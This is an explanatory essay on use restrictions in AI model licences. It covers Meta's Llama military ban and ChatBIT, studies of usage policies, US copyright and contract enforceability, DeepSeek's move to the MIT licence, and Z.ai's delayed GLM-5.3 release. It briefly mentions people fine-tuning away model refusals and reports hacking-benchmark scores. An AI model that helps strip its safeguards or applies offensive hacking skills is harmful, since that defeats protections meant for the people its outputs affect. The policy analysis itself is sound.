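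Meta could do very little about ChatBIT. It had not detected the breach. The public learned of it only because the researchers published their work and journalists read it, and an army that wanted to hide such a project would not publish a paper. Meta could declare the licence terminated and demand that the researchers delete their copies, but they had no reason to obey. A Californian court could rule against them but could not inspect their computers in Beijing. Blocking new downloads would not have helped either, since the researchers already had the files. Meta still controlled the release of its next models.

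On 4 November, three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US government agencies, including those working on defence and national security, and to their suppliers. The announcement, *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI and Strengthen Global Security*, named Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril among the partners. For example, Oracle was working on using Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents, and Scale AI was working on using it to plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Meta argued that America and its allies would benefit if American open models did better than Chinese ones. It later extended the offer to several allied countries.

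The announcement was probably only partly a response to the report. The dates suggest a connection, but Meta could not have enlisted more than a dozen large companies over a weekend.

Meta had no more technical control over the American users than over the Chinese ones. If Lockheed Martin had run Llama 2 on a classified network, Meta would not have known. But Lockheed Martin has lawyers, government contracts and assets in the United States, so it had good reason to get Meta's permission. Meta had no comparable way to enforce its licence against the researchers in China. In effect, the ban had constrained the users who respect licences, and Meta could lift it for them with an announcement.

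Meta did not change its written policy to match these exceptions. AboutCode's copy of the policy for Llama 4, which Meta released in 2025, still forbids military use, keeps the same wording on heavy machinery, and now also mentions American laws on biological and chemical weapons. Someone who read only the policy would conclude that no army may use Llama, because the exceptions are in Meta's announcements and its answers to individual requests. Klyman had already raised the possibility that developers negotiate private contracts with weapons manufacturers whose work their public policies forbid.

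Once Meta made exceptions, its ban on military use became a decision about which armed forces should have the technology. It no longer reflected a judgment that a language model is too unreliable for war, or that war is wrong. Governments normally decide which armed forces get a technology, though many people would think Meta was right to treat the two armies differently.

### From Llama to Muse

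Meta has since changed how it releases models. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes the first model in the new Muse family, announced in April 2026, as proprietary. In August Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a smaller model with 30 billion parameters. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives its licence as Apache 2.0. Baseten's *Meta AI*, a page from a cloud company that runs models for customers, also mentions a usage policy, but people could pass on copies of the model without it. The licence therefore allows any army to use Muse Glimmer, while the ban on military use still applies to Llama 2, released in 2023.

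In October Meta published the weights of a much larger model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that it has 816 billion parameters and can run on two Apple desktop computers. Someone who owns those machines can therefore use it without renting from a cloud company that might notice misuse. Meta gave the model extra safety training because it was publishing the weights, and tested it against its own safety framework's thresholds for release. The announcement describes the new Muse Model License only in commercial terms, saying that it lets many developers use the model for free.

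*Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta is keeping a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary. Withholding a model's weights is the only kind of limit that would have stopped the ChatBIT researchers, who could not have fine-tuned a model they could not download. It also prevents everyone else from running or altering Muse Wonder on their own machines, and Meta still decides whether to impose it.

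### How Meta compared with its peers

In April 2024, Meta's Llama policy contained 44 of the 127 restrictions in Klyman's study, tied with Stability AI's for the most among the 12 developers with open-weight flagship models. The policy of the United Arab Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models, contained six. Among the 18 developers with closed models, the counts ranged from 12 at Perplexity to 69 at Anthropic.

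On average, the open developers had 24.5 restrictions and the closed ones 20. This is surprising, since companies that can enforce their rules might be expected to write more of them. Klyman offers three explanations. First, many open developers copy long standard lists from Responsible AI Licences. Second, open developers with no policy are left out of the average, while the closed group includes small start-ups with short policies. Third, an open developer usually can't enforce its rules against individuals, so adding another may be less of a burden.

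The third explanation fits Meta's conduct quite well, but the averages are weak evidence for it. The number of restrictions varied widely within each group, with a standard deviation of 13.5 for open developers and 15.1 for closed ones. The groups were also small, so the difference of 4.5 between their averages means very little.

Neumann and Jones (2024), in *PRISM*, used Klyman's data and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They made their own classification of developers as open or closed and compared the restrictions by type of harm. Closed developers had more restrictions in most categories, averaging 3.41 on misinformation and deception, for example, against 2.69 for open developers. Neumann and Jones suggest that open developers write fewer rules because they know they can't enforce them. Both papers therefore use the difficulty of enforcement as an explanation, one for why open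 developers have more rules and the other for why they have fewer, and neither tests that explanation.

Neumann and Jones found one large difference in the other direction. Open developers averaged 2.23 restrictions on sensitive and high-risk uses, a category that includes many threats to national security, while closed developers averaged 1.11. These are the uses a developer would most want to stop after giving its model away, but the likely offenders, such as foreign armies, have the least reason to follow a licence.

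A ban can get in the way of useful work even when it has no downside for the developer. Klyman writes that bans on drug-related content may hinder social services that try to make drug use less dangerous. Llama 2's policy includes such a ban, with no exception for this work. A charity that wants a chatbot to warn people about overdoses would have to ignore the policy, ask Meta for permission or choose another model, while a drug dealer would ignore the policy anyway.

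Even for closed models, outsiders know little about how developers enforce their rules. Klyman's figures come from the May 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on how much they disclose. Of 14 developers, ten disclosed some general information about enforcement, eight disclosed whether users could appeal, and seven disclosed whether they gave users a reason for acting against them. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. That could mean that its users were following the policy, that other safeguards were catching the problems, or that nobody was checking for violations.

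Disclosure seems to have got worse since then. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100, though the two scores are not strictly comparable because the researchers changed some of their criteria. They also found companies especially secretive about how people use their models after release.

### Whether a company should be making these rules

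Klyman objects that companies write these policies alone, and largely to reduce their own risks rather than their users'. Customers also have unequal power to change the rules, since a large company may be able to negotiate a more permissive licence while an individual has to accept the standard one. Klyman expects enforcement to be unequal too, as it has been on social media, because marginalised groups have fewer resources to persuade a company that their use is acceptable.

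The Llama case supports much of this argument. The indemnity and the European exclusion protect Meta, and defence contractors obtained an exception to one of the policy's most serious bans. The robotics start-up and the charity can write to the same email address as a government agency, but they have less to offer in return. Some developers have tried to widen participation, for instance by surveying the public about how a model should behave, but they still decide whether to ask and what to do with the answers.

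One reply is that a developer is entitled to refuse to help with something it thinks is wrong. An engineer who won't design missiles isn't trying to govern anyone, and a company that won't let armies use its model could claim the same freedom. Democratic approval seems irrelevant, because people don't need a mandate to withhold their own work. This reply is persuasive when users can easily go elsewhere, but less so when a few companies control the best models and all refuse the same thing, since their refusals then work much like a law.

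The reply also supports some restrictions better than others. It would have justified Meta in keeping Llama from every army, and perhaps in choosing which armies to help. It does not explain why Meta should overrule a safety authority on the use of Llama in an electricity grid, unless Meta sincerely objects to language models managing grids. Most of the 44 restrictions seem to be based more on managing risk than on moral objections.

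Another reply is that the policies work better than the lack of enforcement suggests, because companies follow them out of legal caution, as Klyman expects. This is a good reason for a developer to publish rules, but it doesn't answer the objection about legitimacy. In a way it strengthens that objection, because it matters more who wrote Meta's policy if companies follow it. Careful companies do, so Meta's opinion of robots and power grids affects what they build.

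Rules set by an outside institution are not necessarily better than a developer's own. Baidu and DeepSeek, two of the Chinese developers in Klyman's study, took some of their restrictions directly from Chinese government requirements, including bans on "subverting state power" and "overthrowing the socialist system". Few people outside the Chinese government would consider these restrictions more legitimate because the government required them.

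### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic asked the US Department of Defense for assurances that it would not use Claude, a closed model, for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

The courts have so far disagreed about this treatment. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Anthropic requested a rehearing on 13 October, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law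 firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Meta cannot influence a copy of Llama on a military computer. An army that downloads the weights doesn't have to worry that the developer will change the model or cut off access during a war, which makes open-weight models attractive to armed forces whatever their licences forbid. Anthropic could at least negotiate over its two conditions before the Pentagon got what it wanted. If Meta had set the same conditions for Llama, it would have had to trust the Pentagon to keep them.

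## Taking a breach of a model licence to court

The ChatBIT researchers had little to fear from a Californian court. An American company with offices and a bank account should be easier to sue if it breaks a model's licence.

A small Californian developer releases a language model under a licence that forbids users to impersonate real people without their consent. Anyone who downloads the model from the developer's page must first click to accept the licence. A hobbyist does so, fine-tunes the model to write like someone texting a friend, and uploads the altered copy without the licence to a mirror site, which offers copies of files from elsewhere. A debt-collection agency with offices in Chicago and New York downloads this copy without having to accept anything. When the agency texts debtors in the names of their cousins and old classmates to find out where they work, the developer sues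 it.

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) examines most of the questions this case would raise under American law. Henderson is a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley is a law professor at Stanford. When they published the article in June 2025, they knew of no developer that had asked a court for damages or an injunction over terms like these, so they used cases about song lyrics, social media posts and ordinary software to predict what judges would do.

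### Finding the breach

In January 2024 OpenAI closed the account behind a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, a candidate for the US presidency. A political committee that supported Phillips had used the chatbot to talk to voters. OpenAI could close the account without going to court because the model ran on OpenAI's own servers.

The debt-collection agency runs its copy on its own computers, so the developer has to wait for somebody to report the texts. A debtor might phone the cousin, or an employee might leave the agency on bad terms. Even then, the developer can't tell from the texts which model wrote them. Once the developer sues, the court can make the agency hand over its records, but the developer needs some evidence to reach that stage.

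If the agency had rented the model from a cloud company, it might not know about the licence either. In *Beyond the source code*, Yuskeselieva (2026) argues that cloud companies make the duties in open-weight licences invisible in practice, although the duties still apply in theory.

### Whether copyright protects the weights

Copyright would be the developer's strongest legal claim, because it applies to everyone. Anyone who copies a protected work without permission infringes the copyright, even if they got it from a stranger on a mirror site. The agency would therefore need the developer's permission, which the developer gives only on the licence's terms. Free software licences work this way, and in 2008 a federal appeals court confirmed that the terms of an open source licence can be enforceable conditions of a copyright licence.

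Henderson and Lemley think that copyright probably does not protect model weights, mainly because no human writes them. In 2023 the US Copyright Office said that it would not register works that a machine produces without creative input from a human author. It compared prompting an AI model to giving instructions to a commissioned artist. Henderson and Lemley extend this reasoning to training, where developers choose the data and methods but an automatic process sets the billions of weights. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are arguably just a method for turning inputs into outputs.

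The developer could answer that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though hardly anyone can read it. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is translated from something a programmer wrote, whereas a model's weights are not. This distinction seems right, but the Copyright Office was discussing what AI models produce, not the models themselves, and a judge might give more weight than Henderson and Lemley do to the months of human decisions that go into training.

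The developer's other copyright arguments are weaker. It could claim rights in its collection of training data, but American law protects a collection only if someone selected or arranged it creatively. The developer probably scraped most of its data from other people's websites, and scraping everything available doesn't count as creative selection. The developer could also write some stories, train the model to memorise them, and claim that every copy of the weights contains them. Henderson and Lemley doubt that any AI company would try this, since authors who sue AI companies make much the same claim about their own books. Copyright probably does protect the software that runs the model, but the agency can run the weights with other software.

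Even if copyright protected the weights, it might not help with this rule. Courts distinguish between conditions, which limit the copyright permission, and covenants, which are separate promises that only contract law can enforce. Calling a rule a condition, as BigCode did in its licence, may not be enough, because one federal appeals court requires the condition to be connected to the rights that copyright gives, such as the right to make copies. The agency broke the rule by pretending to be someone's cousin, which has little to do with copying.

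Meta tried to use copyright in 2023, when it sent takedown requests to people hosting unofficial copies of Llama. According to Henderson and Lemley, it eventually gave up as the copies spread and some recipients contested the requests.

### Whether the agency accepted a contract

Without copyright, the developer has to rely on contract law. American courts favour companies that put terms online, treating the terms as contracts even though very few people read them. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) found terms attached to all 86 generative AI tools they studied. Most of the providers had also given themselves, but not their users, the right to change the terms at any time.

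The user still has to do something that counts as agreement. In 2025 a federal appeals court in California distinguished three common arrangements. Courts enforce terms that the user has to click to accept, but not terms that are only posted somewhere on a website. When a notice beside a sign-in button says that using the service means accepting the terms, enforcement depends on the details.

The hobbyist clicked to accept the licence, but the agency didn't, and the mirror site showed the agency no terms. If the hobbyist had left the licence in the download and the agency's engineers had read it, the developer could at least argue that the engineers knew the rules. Henderson and Lemley found that Stability AI itself operated a page on Hugging Face where people could use the company's image generator without seeing a link to any terms.

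### Reaching someone further down the chain

The developer does have a contract with the hobbyist, who broke a promise to pass on the restrictions. But the hobbyist didn't impersonate anyone and probably has little money. A contract binds only the people who made it, so the hobbyist's promise doesn't bind the agency.

Courts have occasionally held that restrictions on a particular object or piece of software bind whoever ends up with it. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this would help, because the restrictions would have to attach to a property right in the weights, which the developer probably doesn't have.

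This is a serious problem for Responsible AI Licences, whose duty to pass on terms comes from free software. The duty works there because programs are copyrighted. Somebody who receives a program without its licence still needs permission to copy it, and only the licence gives that permission. If copyright doesn't cover weights, the agency can copy them without permission and has no reason to look for the missing licence.

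So the developer would probably lose at this point. The remaining obstacles matter only if the agency accepted the licence, so suppose it downloaded the model from the developer's own page and clicked to accept the terms.

### Whether copyright law overrides the contract

Contracts in the United States mostly fall under state law, which federal law can override (lawyers call this preemption). The federal Copyright Act overrides any state-law right that is equivalent to copyright, so that a company can't use a contract to give itself a copyright that Congress chose not to grant. The override can apply even to material that copyright doesn't protect. The developer could therefore lose its copyright claim because copyright doesn't protect the weights, and then lose its contract claim because Congress wanted unprotected material to stay free for anyone to use.

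Courts disagree about when copyright law overrides a contract claim, so it might matter whether the developer sued in Chicago or New York. In 1996 the federal appeals court in Chicago enforced a licence that banned commercial use of a database, reasoning that a simple contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright. Many other courts have followed it.

The federal appeals court in New York has been less willing to allow such claims. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions and showing them in search results. Genius did not own the lyrics, so it sued for breach of its terms of service. The court ruled in 2022 that copyright law overrode the claim, because Genius was in effect trying to control copying.

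A Californian case from 2024 could make a model licence even harder to enforce. The social media company X sued Bright Data for collecting and selling public posts that X hosted but did not own. Judge William Alsup ruled that X was using its terms to build "its own private copyright system", which would get in the way of what Congress intended. That reasoning could defeat a contract even in a court that doesn't consider contracts equivalent to copyright.

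Henderson and Lemley think that a ban on impersonation has a better chance than most restrictions because it is meant to protect people's privacy and identity rather than to control copying. Alsup also accepted that state privacy laws should survive. Bans on using a model to build competing products are the most likely to fail, though developers have an obvious commercial reason to enforce them, which they lack for bans on impersonation.

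Some developers also have a reason not to sue. They train their models on text from other people's websites, many of which now forbid this in their terms. If a developer persuaded a court to enforce its terms against a debt collector, a newspaper might later use the same ruling against the developer.

The developer might try other laws, but Henderson and Lemley expect little from them. The Supreme Court decided in 2021 that the main federal law against hacking does not punish someone just for using lawful access for a forbidden purpose. Another law bans breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, but the Copyright Office does not think fine-tuning away a model's refusals counts as breaking one. The developer can hardly call the weights a trade secret after publishing them.

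### What the developer could win

Suppose the developer does prove that the agency broke a valid contract. Contract damages normally compensate the person who sues for their own losses, but the developer gave the model away for free and lost no sales. The debtors suffered, and perhaps the cousins did too, but the developer cannot collect money for their distress. If newspapers had blamed the developer for the texts, it could claim that the agency had damaged its business, though it would have trouble putting a figure on the loss. Copyright would have been more useful because it can provide set amounts of damages without proof of a particular loss.

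The developer would probably care more about an order to stop. Judges can order a party to keep its promises, and an agency with offices in two American cities would have good reason to obey. But the order would cover only this developer's model, and the agency could download another one released under the MIT licence the same afternoon and carry on texting. The debtors would be no better off, though keeping its own model out of the scheme may matter a good deal to the developer.

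### Statutes or "private fiat"

A law against the conduct itself avoids most of these difficulties. In this case, US federal law already forbids debt collectors to deceive debtors and lets the debtors sue. A debtor would have to prove that the agency lied, but not which model generated the lie, who trained the model or whether anyone had clicked to accept its licence.

The licences for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, forbid harassing people, which would seem to cover making fake nude pictures of them. Henderson and Lemley call this a perfect test case, but they found no developer that had sued any of the many people who did it. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued operators of websites that used altered open models to make such pictures, but relied on California's unfair competition law rather than the models' licences.

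Henderson and Lemley conclude that "statutory provisions, not private fiat" should separate good uses of AI from bad ones and restrict the bad ones. They argue that legislation at least goes through a political process under public oversight, while a company can write its terms to suit itself. They don't assume that legislators will do this well, and they oppose bans on open models. They also warn policymakers against relying on developers for enforcement, which California does by requiring some developers to put a term about labelling AI-generated content in their licences.

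They also worry about how the terms affect people who mean no harm. The Llama 3.2 policy forbids users to get around the model's safety measures and makes no exception for researchers testing how easily this can be done. A careful university might cancel such an experiment because of a rule that criminals will ignore.

Henderson and Lemley's argument for statutes is weakest on speech. The First Amendment to the US Constitution prevents legislators from banning much hateful or false speech, but it does not stop a private company from making its users promise to avoid it. If courts enforced such promises, developers could restrict harmful speech that American governments cannot. Henderson and Lemley see some value in this and would like courts to enforce some narrow rules on responsible use. But a few large companies could then decide, with the courts' help, what people may say with the most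 capable writing tools. Americans who support the First Amendment because they distrust government censors may also object to companies such as Meta having that power.

### Terms that work without a lawsuit

Other lawyers had also questioned these licences. Henderson and Lemley cite Kate Downing's 2023 article *AI Licensing Can't Balance "Open" with "Responsible"*. The legal problems do suggest such a trade-off. A developer could make everyone sign a contract before receiving the weights and forbid them to share copies. That would largely solve the problem of agreement, but few people would call the model open.

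Supporters of Responsible AI Licences can accept much of this and still want the licences, because cautious lawyers may get their companies to comply without a lawsuit. Henderson and Lemley acknowledge that even a company that expects to win may prefer to avoid years of litigation. They have also seen AI companies threaten to enforce their terms, which costs much less than suing.

This argument works for some users and some rules. A hospital that wants to use a restricted model for diagnosis will probably ask for permission or choose another model. The debt collector is already breaking a federal law that debtors and regulators can enforce, so a doubtful licence from a small developer is unlikely to deter it. The effect may also weaken over time as lawyers learn that developers have not been suing and that the weights may have no copyright, because they could then reasonably tell clients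 that the risk is small.

A licence can also express a norm. *Position*, a version of the 2024 paper on standard clauses by McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, supports these licences partly because they let developers release their work while saying which applications they object to. People may take such statements seriously even when no court would enforce them. Henderson and Lemley cite research by the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan showing that people feel they should keep to contracts that the law would not enforce. They also mention a news report that a prominent researcher left Google over its alleged use of ChatGPT's output to train a model, against OpenAI's terms.

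That last example shows a weakness in the argument from norms. The researcher apparently took seriously a rule that mainly protects OpenAI from competition and that Henderson and Lemley consider bad for the public. People who respect whatever a developer writes will respect its self-serving rules along with its good ones. A developer that only wants to express a norm could also do so in a model card, without claiming a legal power it may not have.

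### Whether somebody else could sue

The developer is a poor claimant because it has lost little. It might be better to let the debtors enforce the licence, since they have lost more.

Contract law sometimes allows a person to sue over a breach of a contract they are not a party to. Sonar, a software company, gives the example of a person who pays a baker to deliver a cake to their mother. If the cake never arrives, the mother can sue the baker. Lawyers call her a third-party beneficiary.

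An American lawsuit has been testing whether this works for software licences. Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that promotes free software, bought a television made by Vizio in 2018. The television contained programs under version 2 of the GNU General Public License (GPL). Companies that distribute such programs must provide, or offer to provide, the source code, which is the version that programmers can read and edit. The Conservancy asked for the code, was unhappy with Vizio's answers, and sued as a customer in 2021. Copyright holders had brought all the earlier American cases over this licence, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

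The Conservancy makes two arguments, according to Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source*. The first is that the GPL exists partly to benefit people who receive the software, so anyone who buys the television may demand the code. The second is that Vizio itself promised to provide the code. A menu on its televisions allegedly offered it to anyone who asked, and a Conservancy employee accepted the offer through customer support.

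Vizio argued that copyright law overrode the contract claim, but so far it has lost on that point. A federal judge sent the case back to state court because the claim included an "extra element" that copyright doesn't cover, the Software Freedom Conservancy says. In December 2023 the state court also held that the Copyright Act did not override the claim, according to DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024). These rulings may help anyone who wants to enforce a use restriction, since a ban on impersonation also concerns something other than copying. But they come from trial courts, which other courts need not follow.

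The Conservancy has had less success getting a final ruling on whether customers can sue. Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* (2025) reports that on 4 December 2025 Judge Sandy Leal tentatively ruled that Vizio owed the Conservancy the code. But in February 2026 the judge decided that both arguments depended on disputed facts and had to go to trial. Torque News reported in June that the Conservancy listed the trial for 10 to 19 August 2026.

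Leal also ruled in December 2025 that the GPL does not require Vizio to let customers reinstall altered software or to keep their televisions working afterwards. The Conservancy says it never claimed the televisions had to keep working. An outsider who enforces a licence can obtain only what its terms require.

Even a complete victory for the Conservancy would do little for the debtors. The GPL promises source code to people who receive the software, whereas the developer's licence only restricts what users may do. The debtors would have to show that the developer and the agency meant the ban on impersonation to benefit them. A developer could fix this by stating in the licence that anyone a user impersonates or deceives may enforce the ban. The debtors could then claim for their own losses, which would be easier to prove than the developer's. Baker Botts expects the Conservancy to have trouble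 proving harm because it wants the code rather than money, although the court could order Vizio to hand the code over.

But the mother can sue the baker only because the baker took the order. In the original story, the agency downloaded the model from a mirror site and agreed to nothing, so the debtors have no contract to enforce. Vizio, by contrast, has a strong reason to accept the GPL, because people wrote the programs in its televisions and copyright therefore covers them. The Conservancy's argument about a direct promise would help the debtors only if the agency had promised them that it would follow the model's licence.

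The Hippocratic License, a software licence that forbids uses that violate human rights, has a clause for taking human-rights claims to private arbitrators instead of a court. This could help victims in countries where the courts are slow or hostile. But arbitrators get their authority from the parties' agreement, so the agency could again say that it had never agreed. For such a clause to work with model weights, every site that offers copies would have to make users accept it before they download. Somebody would also have to pay the arbitrators, and a court would have to enforce their decision if the agency refused to comply. A debtor in Chicago would do much better to sue under the debt-collection law, which applies to the agency wherever it got its model.

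## DeepSeek drops its use restrictions and Z.ai adds a condition

A developer that cannot enforce its use restrictions might reasonably stop writing them. The Chinese developer DeepSeek dropped its restrictions in January 2025. Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, added a condition in August 2026. It had released its previous flagship model under the MIT licence, but the licence for the next one, GLM-5.3, requires the largest cloud companies to pass a security review first, and Z.ai decides what that review involves.

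### DeepSeek's change of licence

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model, in December 2024 under a licence with use restrictions. These were close to BigScience's, with an added ban on military use, and anyone who shared the model had to apply the same restrictions to recipients. McDuff and colleagues name DeepSeek's V2 and V3, along with Llama 2 and Gemma, among the releases that made such licences more common.

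A month later DeepSeek released R1, which it had built by training V3 to work through problems step by step. R1 came under the MIT licence, which requires only that people keep the copyright notice and licence text with each copy. A defence contractor that used V3 to summarise intercepted radio messages would break V3's licence. DeepSeek's terms for R1 would allow the same work, so only the law where the contractor operates could prohibit it.

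In its launch announcement, DeepSeek explained the switch only as a way to give "clear open access". It added that people could now train other models on R1's output, but made no argument about misuse.

In practice DeepSeek gave up very little control, because it could not see what people did with V3 and would have had as much trouble enforcing its restrictions in court as any other developer. The change mattered most to careful companies. With V3, a bank's lawyers would have had to check the list of prohibited uses against everything the bank might want to do, and then make sure that each supplier and customer who got a copy accepted the list too. With R1 they had to do neither. DeepSeek also stopped telling people which uses it objected to, which is a loss if such statements influence anyone.

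Some restrictions survived the change. DeepSeek used the MIT licence for later models, including V3.2 in December 2025, but it had released the original V3 under the old terms. It also used R1's output to train several smaller models, two of which were altered versions of Meta's Llama. Meta's terms, including the ban on military use, still applied to those two, and DeepSeek had no power to waive them.

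Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, has changed its terms more than once without settling on either approach. It released the first version of Stable Diffusion in 2022 under a Responsible AI Licence. Its later changes were mainly about who should pay. It put some models under non-commercial terms, and in July 2024 it allowed free commercial use by anyone with annual revenue below $1 million.

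### Why open source licences allow any use

R1's licence follows a rule for software in the Open Source Definition, which the Open Source Initiative has maintained since 1998. Under the definition's sixth criterion, a licence must not "restrict anyone from making use of the program in a specific field of endeavor", such as business or genetic research. Another criterion prohibits discrimination against persons or groups.

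The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) bases its case on the freedoms to use, study, modify and share software "without the need to ask for permission from the rights holder". A ban on medical advice limits the freedom to use the software. So does a rule like Meta's, which requires a robotics company to email Meta to find out whether its work is allowed.

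One good reason for this position is that a software product may contain hundreds of components, and if each came with its own list of forbidden uses, nobody could be confident of complying with all of them. The same problem arises when people build new models by combining or retraining old ones. Another reason is that a licensor has no special standing to decide what strangers may do. A clinic in Nairobi answers to Kenyan law and medical authorities, and it isn't obvious why it should also answer to a company in Hangzhou or California.

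Supporters of open source also point out that the law still applies. Someone who uses R1 to defraud pensioners commits fraud, whatever the licence allows. Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, has argued that a licence clause against torture would be useless, because states enforce licences and a state that wants to torture people will ignore the clause. Meta faced a milder version of this problem with ChatBIT, because it would have needed help from the Chinese authorities to enforce its ban against researchers working for the Chinese army.

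McDuff and Contractor, who helped invent Responsible AI Licences, debated with the open source movement whether such licences count as open source, in a webinar held by the Open Source Initiative. *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?* summarises the discussion. One proposal was to keep the term "open source" for software without use restrictions and to call restricted models "responsible source". This would spare users some confusion, but it does not settle whether the restrictions are a good idea.

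Many developers still choose licences without use restrictions. In May 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) released a new version of OpenMDW, a permissive licence written for AI models, and announced that the chip company Nvidia would use it for future models in four families, including some for robotics. The first version of OpenMDW, as reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *OpenMDW License Agreement, version 1.0*, lets people deal in the model and everything supplied with it "without restriction".

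The Initiative's Open Source AI Definition, published in October 2024, requires more than a permissive licence. The developer must also release the training code and either the training data or a detailed account of how the data was put together. DeepSeek did not publish R1's training data, so R1 does not qualify as Open Source AI despite its open source licence. The Initiative's 2026 post is mostly about this gap between having an open source licence and meeting the definition. It gives the example of Olmo, a language model whose developers published everything. Researchers added new information to Olmo's training data and observed what the model memorised and forgot, which they could not have done with the weights alone.

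The best argument for letting developers set limits is that they know where their models fail, as with the weather model. If its developers had published their training records, a harbour in Portugal or a regulator could have discovered the problem on its own. Full openness weakens the developer's claim to write the rules because it gives other people much of the knowledge that claim depends on. Few developers of leading models are fully open, however.

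### When the law is silent

The open source argument is persuasive about developers. It is much less helpful when no law covers a harmful use.

Suppose an employer runs R1 over its staff's emails to guess who is depressed, then quietly passes those people over for promotion. In many countries, privacy or disability law would forbid this. In a country without such a law, the employer would still breach a licence that bans discrimination, but under the MIT licence it would break no formal rule.

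A supporter of open source would reply, probably rightly, that the country should pass a law. But the legislature might take years, or never act if employers have more influence than their staff. Meanwhile, a court could stretch an old law to cover the emails, a labour inspectorate could issue guidance, a professional body for personnel managers could forbid its members from the practice, or a cloud company could refuse to run the software. These institutions differ greatly in speed, expertise and accountability, and a principle against licence restrictions gives no reason to prefer one over another.

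The Open Source Definition was meant only to classify licences, so it falls to people who use it as an argument about AI policy to say what should happen instead. A restrictive licence would hardly have helped the employees either, since neither they nor DeepSeek could have enforced it.

The argument concerns only the terms of a licence, so it also leaves developers other ways to influence how their models are used. A developer can accept it in full and still delay publication, keep the weights private or train a model to refuse certain requests. Z.ai delayed publication before it added its unusual condition.

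### Why Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3

Z.ai had been an enthusiastic supporter of permissive licences. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, with the weights free for commercial use. In June 2026, Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, presented it as an alternative to closed American models. Tang said the path to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) "must never be enclosed by high walls" (Invezz, 2026).

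Two months later Z.ai began the staged release of GLM-5.3, warning that the model could help attackers. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company planned to withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this delay with OpenAI's and Anthropic's permanent requirement that organisations register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws.

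Z.ai supported its warning with test results in its model card, *GLM-5.3*. The first test in the table below measures how well a model finds known flaws, and the other two measure how well it turns flaws into working attacks. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (score out of 100) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
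| ExploitBench (score out of 100) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit (tasks solved out of 869) | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 was therefore slightly better than the American models at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them. It solved more than three times as many ExploitGym tasks as GLM-5.2 but still failed about 85% of the tasks.

These are Z.ai's own figures, and the footnotes qualify them. *GLM-5.3*, by the Italian technology company noze, explains that Z.ai adjusted the six-hour limit for how fast each model usually produces text, so it does not measure actual elapsed time. The footnotes also do not list the two American models among those Z.ai tested on ExploitGym, so their scores probably came from elsewhere. None of this casts much doubt on the improvement over GLM-5.2. But a company that reports high scores or calls its model alarmingly capable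 is also advertising it.

Z.ai also opened a website listing security flaws that its models had found. Axios reports more than 2,400 flaws, of which over 1,000 were critical or high-severity, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The total covers Z.ai's GLM models generally, so it doesn't show how many flaws GLM-5.3 could find that GLM-5.2 could not. The findings are still evidence that the skill is useful to defenders, who can repair a flaw once they know about it. Z.ai said an open world "must also have an open shield", and offered to scan open source projects for bugs.

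Z.ai also admitted that it could not control how people changed or used the weights once they were public. The two-week delay could give defenders a head start and give Z.ai time to train the model to refuse more requests, though other people could later remove those refusals. *GLM-5.3* (2026), published by KIberblick, a German site for IT professionals, concludes that outsiders cannot judge what the delay achieved.

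Such delays look less effective because, according to the model card, GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and Z.ai got all the improvement from further training. GLM-5.2 was already public under the MIT licence, so another well-funded team could have tried to train similar skills into it without waiting for GLM-5.3 or accepting its terms.

### A security review for the largest hosts

Z.ai published the weights on 25 August according to noze, or 28 August according to KIberblick. SiliconANGLE had reported in mid-August that they would be released under an open source licence. Their licence follows the MIT text almost word for word, but Z.ai added one condition.

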